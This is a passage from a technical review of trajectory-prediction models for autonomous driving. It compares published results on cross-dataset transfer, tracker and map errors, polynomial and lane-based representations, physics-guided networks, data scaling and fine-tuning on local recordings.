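The nearest-neighbour method forecasts by looking up similar recorded tracks, so it fails when there are none. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, lost only 7%, but its error was already above 4 m before the shift. A small percentage loss is useful only if the initial error is also low, as it was for LaneGCN. Ye and colleagues think LaneGCN lost little accuracy because it uses a lot of information about how lane centrelines lie relative to one another.

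They also have evidence that the withheld scenes weren't simply harder. When they gave HiVT positions measured along and across the lane, its error on those scenes fell to 1.26 m, close to its 1.24 m error on familiar scenes with the same input.

In these two tests, the neural networks that use a map performed 5% to 29% worse on unfamiliar layouts. AutoBot performed 23% to 104% worse when moved between nuPlan cities. The metrics and baselines differ, and every withheld layout was still American, so one range can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other. But AutoBot's 29% loss on new layouts is well below most of its losses between cities, and differences in driving behaviour and layouts stranger than any in the Waymo dataset may explain part of the gap.

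## How the sensor setup, tracking and maps affect predictions

A predictor used on another dataset also receives tracks and a map made with different sensors and software. Mistakes in processing the sensor readings appear in its input as wrong positions, missing vehicles and misplaced lanes.

### From hardware to inputs

A detector locates objects in each lidar scan or set of camera images. A tracker then links these detections over time and works out each object's speed and heading. If a parked van hides a cyclist for a second, the tracker may drop the cyclist and start a new track when the cyclist reappears, so the predictor gets half a second of history instead of two seconds. In a crowd, the tracker may swap two pedestrians, so that each track contains a sideways jump that neither pedestrian made. Sensors with a shorter range or a lower mounting position cause more of these problems.

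The labelling method affects how many such errors end up in a dataset. According to Ettinger and colleagues, most earlier motion datasets used the output of the car's own software as ground truth because labelling by hand was expensive. Those tracks can contain physically inconsistent movements or split one object into two. A predictor trained on them learns from errors in both the past motion it receives as input and the future motion it is trained to predict.

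Feng and colleagues list the differences they had to deal with before comparing three datasets. The table also shows how often each dataset has labels and who or what produced the labels.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| Labels per second | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Source of tracks | Software | Software, after the drive | Human annotators |
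| Track coordinates | 2D | 3D | 2D |
| Object size included | No | Yes | No |
| Map range | about 200 m | about 200 m | about 500 m |
| Distance between map points | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m | about 1 m |
| Map coordinates | 2D | 3D | 2D |

Converting the data to one format removes most of these differences, but not the errors in the tracks. Feng and colleagues describe all the tracks as having ten positions a second, so four out of five positions in nuScenes must have been interpolated. Interpolation makes these tracks look smoother than tracks measured ten times a second.

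### How a small position error grows

Suppose a car drives at constant speed, and each measurement of its position along the road has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A simple predictor calculates the speed from the last two positions, measured 0.1 s apart. The difference between the two positions has an error of √2 × 0.1 = 0.14 m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a speed error of 1.4 m/s, which adds up to 8.5 m over six seconds.

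A better predictor fits a straight line through the whole history. The error in its speed estimate is

σ_v = σ / √(Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ are the measurement times and t̄ is their average. The sum grows quickly with the length of the history.

| Positions used | Speed error | Resulting error after 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Last two, 0.1 s apart | 1.41 m/s | 8.5 m |
| Last two, 0.5 s apart | 0.28 m/s | 1.7 m |
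| 1 s of history, 10 per second | 0.095 m/s | 0.57 m |
| 2 s of history, 2 per second | 0.063 m/s | 0.38 m |
| 2 s of history, 10 per second | 0.036 m/s | 0.22 m |
| 5 s of history, 10 per second | 0.010 m/s | 0.06 m |

The same 0.1 m of noise can therefore add 6 cm or 8.5 m to the prediction error, depending on how the predictor uses the track. A neural network learns how to use the track from its training data. If the training tracks are very smooth, the last two positions already give an accurate speed, so the network gains little in training from averaging over more of them. It may then predict poorly on rougher tracks that a network trained on rough tracks would handle well.

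Real errors are also harder to remove than independent noise. When a half-hidden car comes into view, the detector's estimate of its centre may drift forward by 0.3 m over a second. This adds 0.3 m/s to the car's apparent speed, or 1.8 m to its predicted position after six seconds, and fitting a line through that second of positions doesn't remove the error.

### Shorter histories

A new setup can make a predictor less accurate in two ways. The inputs may contain less information, which would hurt any predictor, or they may just differ from the inputs it was trained on. Retraining on the new inputs can only fix the second problem, so comparing the original predictor with a retrained one shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from each.

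In *Adapting to Length Shift*, Xu and Fu trained AgentFormer, a transformer network, on nuScenes with four past positions (two seconds) and tested it with fewer. They compared it with separate copies trained for each shorter length.

| Past positions at test | minFDE, trained on four | minFDE, trained on the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.89 m | 3.89 m |
| 3 | 4.10 m | 3.97 m |
| 2 | 4.53 m | 4.23 m |

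Going from four positions to two adds 0.64 m of error. Retraining removes 0.30 m of that, so a little under half of the increase comes from the mismatch between training and test inputs. For minADE, the mismatch accounts for 60% of the increase.

Xu and Fu trace the mismatch to two parts of the network. A transformer adds numbers to each position to mark its place in the sequence, and in AgentFormer those numbers depend on the length of the history. The network also rescales its internal values using settings learned at one length, but the average and spread of those values change with length. Xu and Fu train one network on short, medium and long histories together, with separate place markers and rescaling for each length. They also train the short-history forecasts to match the long-history ones. Given two past positions, the resulting network had a minFDE of 3.91 m, almost as good as the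 original given four.

The tests support both explanations, since the error with two positions rose to 4.33 m without separate place markers and to 4.30 m without separate rescaling. But leaving out the matching step raised it slightly more, to 4.39 m, so part of the improvement comes from better training rather than from fixing the mismatch. Ordinary fine-tuning on two positions gave an error of 4.32 m and made the network worse on four positions, where the error was 4.43 m.

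Feng and colleagues gave every model two seconds of history, so history length can't explain the cross-dataset losses they measured. History length would matter to a company that changed its sensors and got shorter tracks.

### Real tracker output

Most benchmarks supply clean tracks, so *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* warns that their scores may be a poor guide to performance in a moving car. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on nuScenes by giving two predictors trained on clean data, AgentFormer and LaPred, the output of real detectors and trackers.

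Ordinary metrics such as minFDE score only vehicles that have a forecast, so they leave out those the detector missed. Xu and colleagues therefore also used forecasting average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected vehicle is within 2 m of a real one and the best predicted path ends within 4 m of the true endpoint. Missed vehicles and false detections lower the score.

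| Tracks given to LaPred | Average precision | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positions and identities | 0.757 | 2.32 m |
| Labelled positions, identities from a tracker | 0.730 | 2.51 m |
| Camera detector and tracker (MUTR3D, larger version) | 0.198 | 3.04 m |

When the tracker only had to group positions by vehicle, it made 165 identity errors and the forecasts got slightly worse. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) also reports slightly worse forecasts overall with a real tracker, and visibly worse ones in crowded scenes where identities were swapped. Swapped tracks seriously harm the forecasts for the road users involved, but they are too rare to change the average much.

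Detection errors did far more harm. The camera system's error counts imply that it missed about 65% of the labelled vehicles. It misplaced the ones it found by about half a metre on average. The rise in minFDE from 2.32 to 3.04 m probably understates the damage, since the vehicles the system found were presumably easier to see.

Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on tracker output did not easily close the gap. That makes sense, because a predictor can't forecast a vehicle that isn't in its input. They also compared LaPred with UniAD, a single network trained jointly for perception and prediction, using UniAD's tracks and five paths for each. LaPred had the better average precision (0.123 against 0.094), and they conclude that joint training brings no advantage. *PPT* (2024) repeats this conclusion and adds that it's still unclear how best to deal with perception errors. But UniAD had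 the lower endpoint error (3.81 m against 4.68 m), so joint training may have helped with the vehicles that both could forecast.

### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

Many trackers estimate how uncertain each position is, but most predictors treat the position as exact. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, studied how this affects forecasts on nuScenes. The endpoint error of their baseline, Trajectron++, after three seconds was 2.34 m with labelled vehicles and 3.66 m with a real lidar detector and tracker. They had trained it on the real tracker's output, so a mismatch with the training inputs doesn't explain the extra 1.3 m.

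The forecasts also became more overconfident with the real tracker. If a predictor's spread is right, about 86% of vehicles should end up inside its two-standard-deviation contour. With labelled vehicles, 45% did, and with the real tracker, only 15% did. A planner relying on those contours would greatly overestimate its free space.

Ivanovic and colleagues found that merely giving the predictor the tracker's uncertainty as another input doesn't change its output. Training rewards a high probability density at the recorded position, and the density there is highest when the prediction is centred exactly on that position with a spread of nearly zero. They therefore added a penalty for the distance between the predicted distribution and a bell curve centred on the recorded position and as wide as the tracker's uncertainty. With the real tracker, this raised the share inside the contour from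 15% to 55% and cut the endpoint error to 3.09 m.

When the sensors change, such a predictor needs to respond correctly to noise levels that were absent from its training data. Ivanovic and colleagues tested this only in a simulation of three charged particles, where a model trained with large uncertainties gave suitably narrow forecasts when the uncertainties were small. They didn't test the opposite change, to noisier inputs, which is the dangerous one for a car.

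### Maps drawn while driving

Surveyed maps are expensive to make and keep up to date, so some systems build a map from the car's sensor data as it drives. Xu and colleagues gave such online maps to the two predictors, with and without fine-tuning. They also tested an empty map as a control. The table shows minFDE.

| Map | AgentFormer, direct | AgentFormer, fine-tuned | LaPred, direct | LaPred, fine-tuned |
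|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 3.88 m | – | 2.34 m | – |
| Online (SimpleBEV for AgentFormer, MapTR for LaPred) | 7.07 m | 3.94 m | 4.86 m | 3.47 m |
| Empty | 6.17 m | 4.22 m | 5.15 m | 3.42 m |

Without fine-tuning, AgentFormer did worse with an online map than with no map. Fine-tuning removed 98% of the increase in its error, so mismatch caused almost all of that increase. For LaPred, fine-tuning removed only 55%, and the fine-tuned predictor's endpoint error was about the same with an online map as with an empty one.

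Xu and colleagues conclude that online maps can't yet replace surveyed ones, and suggest that the online maps' short range around the car may be one reason. The conclusion fits LaPred better than AgentFormer, whose average precision recovered to 0.361, compared with 0.388 on the surveyed map. The mapping systems date from 2023, so the remaining gap may be smaller now. The finding that switching maps without retraining harms predictions should stay relevant longer, since it would also apply to a company that bought good maps in a different style from a new supplier.

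Which parts of the map are missing also matters, because lanes and drivable areas were more useful to both predictors than the lines that divide lanes and roads. ViP3D, another network that combines perception and prediction, had an endpoint error of 5.94 m with both an empty map and a surveyed one. It evidently did not use the map, so map errors would not affect it.

### Vehicle and roadside views

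For *V2X-Seq*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) recorded traffic at 28 junctions in Beijing with sensors on cars and beside the road. In 50,000 of their scenes, the car and roadside sensors recorded the same junction at the same time. They tested two predictors on these scenes, using five seconds of past motion to predict the next five.

| Use of roadside tracks | HiVT minADE | HiVT minFDE | TNT minFDE |
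|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 m | 2.59 m | 24.15 m |
| Added to the car's tracks during driving | 1.27 m | 2.36 m | 17.25 m |
| Used only for earlier training | 1.52 m | 2.27 m | 9.23 m |

Adding roadside tracks cut HiVT's minADE by 18%, which gives a rough idea of how much the car's limited view worsens its predictions. TNT also improved greatly, but it was 24 m off without those tracks, so it wasn't working properly and HiVT is the better guide. The test didn't include transmission delays, so the gain on a real road would probably be smaller.

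The bottom row is more relevant to changing views. HiVT was trained first on 80,000 roadside scenes, then on the car's data, and received only the car's tracks in the test. Its minFDE fell by 12%, so at least some of what it learned from the roadside view carried over. But more training data of any kind might have had a similar effect, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare the roadside scenes with 80,000 extra scenes recorded from cars.

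They also did not train a predictor on one view and test it on the other. *RetroMotion* (2025) tests three Waymo-trained predictors on V2X-Seq, but averages the results over the vehicle, roadside and combined views, which hides any difference between the views. The predictors' average brier-minFDE scores range from 2.04 to 2.36.

### Drone views

A drone 100 m above a junction records nearly everything, so its tracks have fewer gaps than a car's. But they also include road users that a car's sensors couldn't have detected, such as vehicles hidden behind a lorry.

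For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed six busy places in Taiwan. About 70% of the road users they tracked were pedestrians, cyclists or people on scooters and motorcycles. They trained MTR on the resulting dataset, on SinD (drone footage of Chinese junctions) and on two datasets recorded from cars. The table gives brier-minFDE.

| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo | Tested on SinD | Tested on HetroD |
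|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (car) | 2.95 | 10.43 | 5.14 | 6.76 |
| Waymo (car, 30% of the data) | 4.01 | 2.28 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| SinD (drone) | 16.07 | 26.34 | 2.06 | 3.30 |
| HetroD (drone) | 21.39 | 26.49 | 3.71 | 0.44 |

Models trained on drone footage fail badly on car data, and they do better on each other's data than car-trained models do. MTR starts from typical endpoints, called anchors, normally taken from its training data. Anchors from slow, dense traffic might not reach far enough for a fast road, so Chen and colleagues supplied anchors from the test dataset. They write that a substantial gap remained, without giving figures, and conclude that the viewpoint is the likely cause.

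The evidence doesn't establish this. Anchors are only candidate endpoints, and MTR still selects among them using what it learned from scooters in Taiwan. SinD resembles HetroD in traffic as well as viewpoint, since 62% of its road users are pedestrians or on two wheels, compared with 12% in Waymo. On HetroD, the Waymo-trained model was 43% worse than the SinD-trained one for cars, trucks and buses, 88% worse for two-wheelers and 144% worse for pedestrians. If viewpoint were the main cause, one would expect a large gap for cars too.

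The 0.44 is also too favorable a baseline, because the training and test scenes came from the same six places. When Chen and colleagues tested MTR in places it had not trained on, its score rose to 1.17. Those scenes were recorded with the same drone method in the same country, so the viewpoint can't explain the increase.

In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) got a much more encouraging result from drone footage of three places in Germany and one in San Francisco. They trained the predictor ScePT, limited it to one predicted path per road user, and tested it on nuScenes. The table shows the endpoint error after four seconds.

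| Training data | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.00 m | 1.04 m |
| Munich drone footage | 3.05 m | 0.99 m |
| nuScenes and Munich | 1.67 m | 0.98 m |
| nuScenes and all German footage | 1.73 m | 0.93 m |
| nuScenes and all drone footage | 1.72 m | 0.93 m |

The improvement from 3.00 to 1.67 m is compatible with *HetroD*, because Selzer and Flohr added drone footage to car data, while Chen and colleagues replaced one with the other. Extra data can help a model even if it would be a poor substitute for the model's own data. But the model trained only on Munich drone footage was just 2% worse on nuScenes vehicles than the local model, which conflicts with the idea that a drone's viewpoint by itself ruins forecasts for car data.

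The most likely explanation is that the two experiments differ in more than viewpoint. Munich's cars may behave more like the cars in Boston and Singapore than Taiwan's scooters do, the forecasts are shorter, and ScePT is a different network from MTR. The local ScePT model also looks like a weak baseline, since adding about 500 scenes from a single junction nearly halved its error. Selzer and Flohr observe that the added footage made the model's forecasts more cautious, so the footage may mainly have corrected a tendency to predict too much movement.

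### Separating the sensors from the city

Existing cross-dataset tests can't separate sensor effects from city effects, because converting the datasets to one format removes only the differences that people know how to convert. The distances that Westny and colleagues measured between datasets also mix the two effects, because the encoder's input includes any errors in the tracks.

Experiments that change one factor at a time show that location and tracking can each have a large effect on prediction error. A change of city as much as doubled AutoBot's brier-minFDE when the recording method stayed the same. Trajectron++ had a 56% larger endpoint error when a real tracker replaced the labels on the same streets. These figures come from different networks and metrics, so they can't be used to work out how much each factor contributes to the accuracy lost between datasets. My guess is that streets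 and traffic account for most of the loss between Waymo and nuScenes, since both have tracks refined or labelled after the drive, and that sensors matter more when a predictor moves from such data into a car.

 The tests so far don't settle it.

Recording the same traffic with two sensor setups would separate the effect of the sensors from the effect of the city. Two cars with different sensors could drive in convoy through one city and then another. A predictor trained on the first car's tracks in the first city could then forecast the same vehicles at the same moments from each car's tracks. Any difference in error would come from the sensors and tracking, because the streets, the drivers and what the vehicles did next would be identical. Comparing the predictor's error in the two cities, using only the first car's tracks, would give the effect of the city. Testing it on the second car's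 tracks in the second city would show whether the two losses in accuracy add up or make each other worse.

Both forecasts would need to be scored against the same carefully labelled future trajectories, or label errors would be confused with forecast errors. Training another predictor on the second car's tracks would also show how much of the sensor effect comes from a mismatch that retraining can fix.

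V2X-Seq's 50,000 paired scenes record which vehicle and roadside tracks belong to the same road user, so researchers could train a model on one view and test it on the other without changing the traffic. But all of the dataset's junctions are in one district of Beijing, so measuring the effect of the city as well would require a second set of paired recordings from another city.

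## Model designs, training data and adaptation that reduce the loss

Before moving a motion predictor to a new place, engineers can build in facts that hold everywhere, such as the limits on how sharply a car can turn, or train it on more varied driving. After the move, they can retrain it on recordings from the new place.

### Tracks and lanes as polynomials

Datasets differ in how noisy their tracks are and how densely they sample their maps. Replacing each list of points with a smooth curve reduces both differences. Yao (2026) uses such curves throughout a predictor called EP ("Everything Polynomial") in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*.

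A curve of degree N has N + 1 control points, w₀ to w_N. Its position at time τ, which runs from 0 to 1, is

p(τ) = Σₙ C(N, n) τⁿ (1 − τ)^(N−n) wₙ

where C(N, n) is the binomial coefficient. The curve starts at the first control point and ends at the last, and the points in between pull it towards them. EP uses degree 5 for five seconds of history, so six control points (12 numbers) replace 50 recorded positions (100 numbers), and the input has the same size at any sampling rate.

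Yao represents lanes as degree-3 polynomials with four control points each. This gives lanes from both datasets the same format, although Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane segment as its two endpoints and Waymo stores a string of points along it. Long, winding Waymo lanes don't fit a single curve, so Yao repeatedly splits them in half until the average error of each piece is below 0.1 m.

A degree-5 curve has only six control points, so it cannot follow 50 independent position errors. If each position is off by about 0.1 m, an ordinary least-squares fit reduces the typical error to 0.1 × √(6/50) = 0.035 m. The error is still about 0.07 m at the latest position, which matters most for a forecast, because the fit has data on only one side of it. Yao therefore uses a Kalman filter, which updates the control points with each new position and velocity and gives less weight to noisier measurements.

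Such curves can represent real driving closely. Degree-6 curves fit eight seconds of Waymo vehicle tracks with an average error of 3.7 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm across it, far below the error of any forecast. Some tracks were more than a metre off their curves, and the ones Yao inspected had physically implausible measurements.

EP's forecasts are also curves. The network outputs a position, velocity and acceleration at both three and six seconds ahead. Together with the vehicle's current position, these determine the seven control points of a degree-6 curve, so every forecast is smooth and starts close to where the vehicle is.

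### Tests between Argoverse 2 and Waymo

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) compared EP (0.3 million parameters) with two predictors that use ordinary lists of points, Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) and QCNet (7.6 million). To make the Argoverse 2 and Waymo datasets compatible, they gave every model five seconds of history, tested it on the next 4.1 seconds, kept only lane centrelines and crosswalks from the maps, and chose one fully visible target per scene. This left about 200,000 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo. The thesis extends this comparison.

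EP has two main versions, which differ in how they learn from road users other than the selected targets. Forecasting contests usually score only the targets, but the recordings also show where everyone else went. EP-F follows Forecast-MAE, which describes the scene relative to the target and is also trained to predict a single path for each of the other road users. EP-Q follows QCNet, which treats every road user as a target and predicts six paths for each, using that road user's own coordinates.

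The table gives the endpoint error in metres, with one path allowed and with six.

| Predictor | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 to Waymo | Trained and tested on Waymo | Waymo to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One path** | | | | |
| QCNet | 2.30 | 3.37 | 2.18 | 4.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.46 | 4.34 | 2.32 | 4.07 |
| EP-F | 2.56 | 3.45 | 2.16 | 3.72 |
| EP-Q | 2.83 | 2.94 | 2.16 | 3.61 |
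| **Six paths** | | | | |
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

When the four models are trained on Argoverse 2 and limited to one predicted path, EP-Q has the highest error on Argoverse 2 but the lowest on Waymo. With six paths, QCNet still has a lower error than EP-Q on Waymo, so the thesis's conclusion that EP-Q was the strongest model in this direction is overstated. When the models are trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, EP-Q has the lowest error with both one path and six, though its lead with six is only 0.01 m.

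It's hard to say how much of this is due to the polynomials. EP-F and Forecast-MAE treat other road users the same way, and on Waymo EP-F's single predicted path ends 0.9 m closer to the true endpoint than Forecast-MAE's. But the two networks also differ in size and architecture, and Yao did not train EP on ordinary lists of points, which would have isolated the polynomials' effect.

Training on every road user seems to matter about as much. Going from EP-F to EP-Q removes another 0.5 m on Waymo. QCNet's one-path error rose by 1.80 m on the move to Waymo when it was trained only on the targets, and by 1.07 m when it was trained on every road user. Forecast-MAE's more limited training on other road users brought no such benefit. The effect isn't reliable, though, because from Waymo to Argoverse 2 it helped EP but made no difference to QCNet.

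### Why Waymo-trained models did badly on Argoverse 2

Yao and colleagues were surprised to find that models trained on Argoverse 2 transferred better than models trained on the larger Waymo dataset. EP-Q's average error with one predicted path fell by 2% when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, and rose by 78% when it moved the other way.

Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Waymo's tracks are cleaner, so a model trained on them may be unprepared for noise. Second, Waymo's makers favoured targets that turn, brake or accelerate after the first 1.1 seconds, but making the datasets compatible meant using five seconds of history, so much of that behaviour has already happened when the forecast begins. To check this, they measured how far Waymo's targets depart from constant speed in a straight line over the 4.1 seconds being forecast, and found smaller departures after five seconds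 of history than after 1.1. Yao adds a third possible reason, that all the models used settings tuned for Argoverse 2.

Much of the surprise may come from the comparison itself, because the 78% rise is for one model on two different sets of test scenes. As with the nuPlan cities, it is fairer to test a model trained elsewhere and a locally trained one on the same scenes.

| Predictor | Argoverse 2 model against the local one, on Waymo | Waymo model against the local one, on Argoverse 2 |
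|---|---|---|
| QCNet | +54% | +83% |
| Forecast-MAE | +87% | +66% |
| EP-F | +60% | +45% |
| EP-Q | +36% | +28% |

These figures use the one-path errors. Only QCNet does clearly worse when moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2, and this also holds for the six-path errors. However, the local EP models are weak on Argoverse 2, which makes EP look better than it should in the right-hand column.

QCNet ran out of memory on Waymo's maps, so Yao and colleagues limited its input to the 50 nearest road users and 80 nearest map elements, and they offered this as a possible explanation for its poor result. In the thesis, Yao raised the map limit to 150 elements. The increase in QCNet's six-path average error only shrank from 102% to 95%, so the map limit probably wasn't the main problem.

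Depending on the comparison, the Waymo-trained models did 28% to 83% worse on Argoverse 2 than the local models, even though they had more than twice as much training data.

EP is less accurate than QCNet when both are tested on the dataset they were trained on. On Argoverse 2's official six-second task, EP-F's endpoint error with six paths is 1.53 m, compared with 1.24 m for QCNet, but EP-F runs about 26 times faster on the same hardware. Its inputs include only road users, lanes and crossings, so they omit objects such as a barrier around a construction site.

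### Measuring position along the lane

Polynomials put lanes in a comparable format, but a bend still looks different from a straight road. Ye and colleagues remove that difference with Frenet coordinates, which give a vehicle's position as its distance s along the lane's centre line and its sideways offset d from that line.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s for three seconds. On a straight lane, it ends up 30 m ahead. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 m, it turns through 30/50 = 0.6 radians and ends up 50 × sin 0.6 = 28.2 m ahead and 50 × (1 − cos 0.6) = 8.7 m to the left. In Frenet coordinates, both paths end at s = 30 m and d = 0. A network that has seen only straight roads can therefore forecast the car's motion around the bend by continuing at the same speed along the lane, and a final step converts the forecast back to Cartesian coordinates.

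The method needs a reference lane for each vehicle. Ye and colleagues score every nearby centreline by how close it lies to the vehicle's past track. They then slide the centreline onto the vehicle and score it again to compare only the shapes, and pick the lane with the highest total.

On the road shapes withheld from training, the conversion cut the endpoint error of the predictor WIMP from 1.25 to 1.15 m and that of LaneGCN from 1.16 to 1.12 m. HiVT did almost as well there as on familiar shapes. The conversion also raised these three networks' errors on familiar roads by 0.6% to 2.4%. The nearest-neighbour method shows most clearly why the conversion works. Its error on withheld shapes fell from 3.75 to 2.02 m because, after straightening, it could find similar recorded tracks.

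The method may pick the wrong lane before a fork, where a car's past track can fit both branches equally well. If it picks the straight lane for a car that is about to turn, the turn appears as a large sideways drift. An error in the position of a centreline in an online map would also affect every position measured from that centreline. Lane-based coordinates also don't account for differences in local driving habits.

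Adding lane-based measurements as inputs is easier than changing the coordinates, but it may not help. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) gave QCNet each vehicle's speed along and across its lane, as well as speed limits, stop lines and other details, using their own recordings from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale. The brier-minFDE was 1.29 without these inputs and between 1.29 and 1.30 with them. The team tested the added inputs only on the dataset they trained on, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on other datasets.

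### Building in how cars move

The mechanics of steering stay the same from city to city, even though road layouts vary. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) build those mechanics into a network and also try to make it ignore local details of the map.

The mechanics come from the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. For a car at position (x, y) with heading θ and speed v, the rates of change are

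ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan δ / L, v̇ = a

where δ is the steering angle, L the distance between the wheels and a the acceleration. The network estimates only how fast the heading and speed change. A numerical solver then works out the path step by step from the car's current state, so a car can't slide sideways. Six small networks produce six such paths.

Several more network layers then combine these paths with information about the scene, and a last layer outputs the forecast. The paths are a good starting point because they follow the equations, but nothing forces the final forecast to satisfy them.

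The network represents the map as a set of learned features. During training, Zong and colleagues replace half of these features with random numbers and penalise the network if its forecast changes, so the forecast has to depend on the other half. They describe that half as the features common to all cities. This seems too strong, because the random numbers carry no information about what differs between cities, and in one of the two experiments all the training data came from Pittsburgh. The step may work simply because it limits how much map detail the network can memorise.

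They tested the model in two transfers without retraining it on the new dataset. In the first, they trained it on 35,058 Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan and tested it on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. In the second, they trained it on a tenth of Waymo's scenes and tested it on nuPlan. The table gives brier-minFDE averaged over three training runs.

| Predictor | Pittsburgh to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
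|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided Causal Model | 2.86 | 2.56 |
| Wayformer | 3.30 | 2.64 |
| AutoBot | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.88 | 2.62 |
| Forecast-MAE | 3.97 | 2.99 |

The lead over the next-best predictor is 13% in the first transfer and 2% in the second. The two training sets are not very different in size (the tenth of Waymo used is about 49,000 scenes), but Waymo's scenes come from six cities instead of one. Perhaps a network can learn from varied data much of what Zong and colleagues built in by hand. This is only a guess, because the test scenes also differ.

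Both parts of the design seem to help. On nuScenes, the full model's score of 2.65 worsened to 3.20 without the physics, 3.31 without the map step and 4.57 without either. But the full model scored 2.86 in the main comparison. That unexplained difference of 0.2 is nearly half its lead over Wayformer, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of any of these effects. Zong and colleagues also give no scores for a locally trained model, so we can compare the predictors in a new city but can't tell how much of the accuracy loss the design removed.

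### Whether more data is enough

The largest study of scale is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the developer Waymo (2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as the public Waymo dataset contains. The researchers trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters and measured how the error fell as training compute increased.

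They report that the loss, a measure of how poorly the network predicts each next movement, follows a power law with a floor:

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became. Extra computing was best used to enlarge the network faster than the dataset. For ten times the computing, their exponents imply a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. The distance errors also fell, and so did the number of failures when they fine-tuned the networks to drive a simulated car.

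This is good evidence that scale improves forecasts in places like those in the training data, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not hold out a city, so we can infer little from it about new ones. They aren't sure what causes the floor. It could be real unpredictability, but they suspect that the dataset's limited size, overlapping examples and the simple inputs contribute.

Baniodeh and colleagues came closest to testing transfer when they removed Waymo's own car from the training targets and then had the networks forecast it. Ten miles of observing other vehicles were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. They present such passive observation as a possible way to enter new areas without large recording campaigns, but this is a developer's hope rather than a finding. If anything, the result suggests caution, because data on other vehicles was less than a third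 as useful as data on the car's own driving, even with the same streets and sensors.

Results on public datasets are similar. Pooling the datasets helped in most of the tests by Feng and colleagues, but those tests did not settle whether it helps in new places. In Yao's tests, a larger training set from elsewhere did not make up for the lack of local data. So adding data helps, but there's no good evidence that it eliminates the loss by itself, and what the data cover probably matters more than how much there is.

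Choosing training data by coverage can lead to the wrong dataset. When Chen and colleagues trained MTR separately on Waymo and on the Chinese drone dataset SinD, the SinD model did four times worse on nuScenes than the Waymo model. Yet in the embedding that Westny and colleagues trained without Waymo, nuScenes has a divergence of only 37 from SinD, against 134 from Waymo, which would favour SinD. The two studies used different networks and forecast lengths, but a gap that large suggests testing a model trained on the recommended dataset on a few local recordings before committing to that dataset.

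### Retraining on local data

A company that has recorded some traffic in the new city can fine-tune its predictor on those recordings. In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took a QCNet model trained on Argoverse 2 and fine-tuned it on Korean data. The Korean recordings come from two cars on set routes in Daejeon and Sejong and contain about 494,000 training trajectories. The predictor gets two seconds of history and forecasts the next four.

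| Training | Korean data used | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data only | None | 0.767 m | 1.460 m |
| Korean data only | All | 0.540 m | 2.720 m |
| US data, then the whole network on Korean data | All | 0.205 m | 0.721 m |
| US data, then only the decoder on Korean data | All | 0.182 m | 0.444 m |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the last approach has a 66% lower minADE than training on Korean data alone. But something seems to have gone wrong with that baseline, because its endpoint error is five times its average error. If the error grew steadily with time, the ratio would be two. A ratio of five means that it grew with about the fourth power of time. Nearly half a million trajectories should be enough to avoid this, so the cause is probably the training rather than a shortage of data.

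The comparison with the unadapted US model is more useful. Retraining only the decoder cut the endpoint error by 70%, and retraining everything cut it by 51%. It's plausible that the encoder, which processes tracks and maps, had already learned patterns that hold in Korea, and that retraining it on a narrower dataset did harm. But Park and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

It is unclear how much of the 70% has to do with Korean driving. QCNet was trained on five seconds of history but had only two in Korea, and Xu and Fu found with AgentFormer that a change in history length alone worsens predictions. Fine-tuning also corrects that mismatch. Since the two cars followed set routes, the test scenes may also come from streets in the fine-tuning data.

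### How little local data might do

Half a million trajectories is a lot for a company to collect in a new city. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports an adaptation with far less data. Its developers first trained the network on NGSIM, a set of fixed-camera recordings of American motorways. They then froze the part that processes each vehicle's track and retrained the rest with only eight passes over data from about 729 vehicles at one Chinese expressway site. They tested it at a second site with a different layout.

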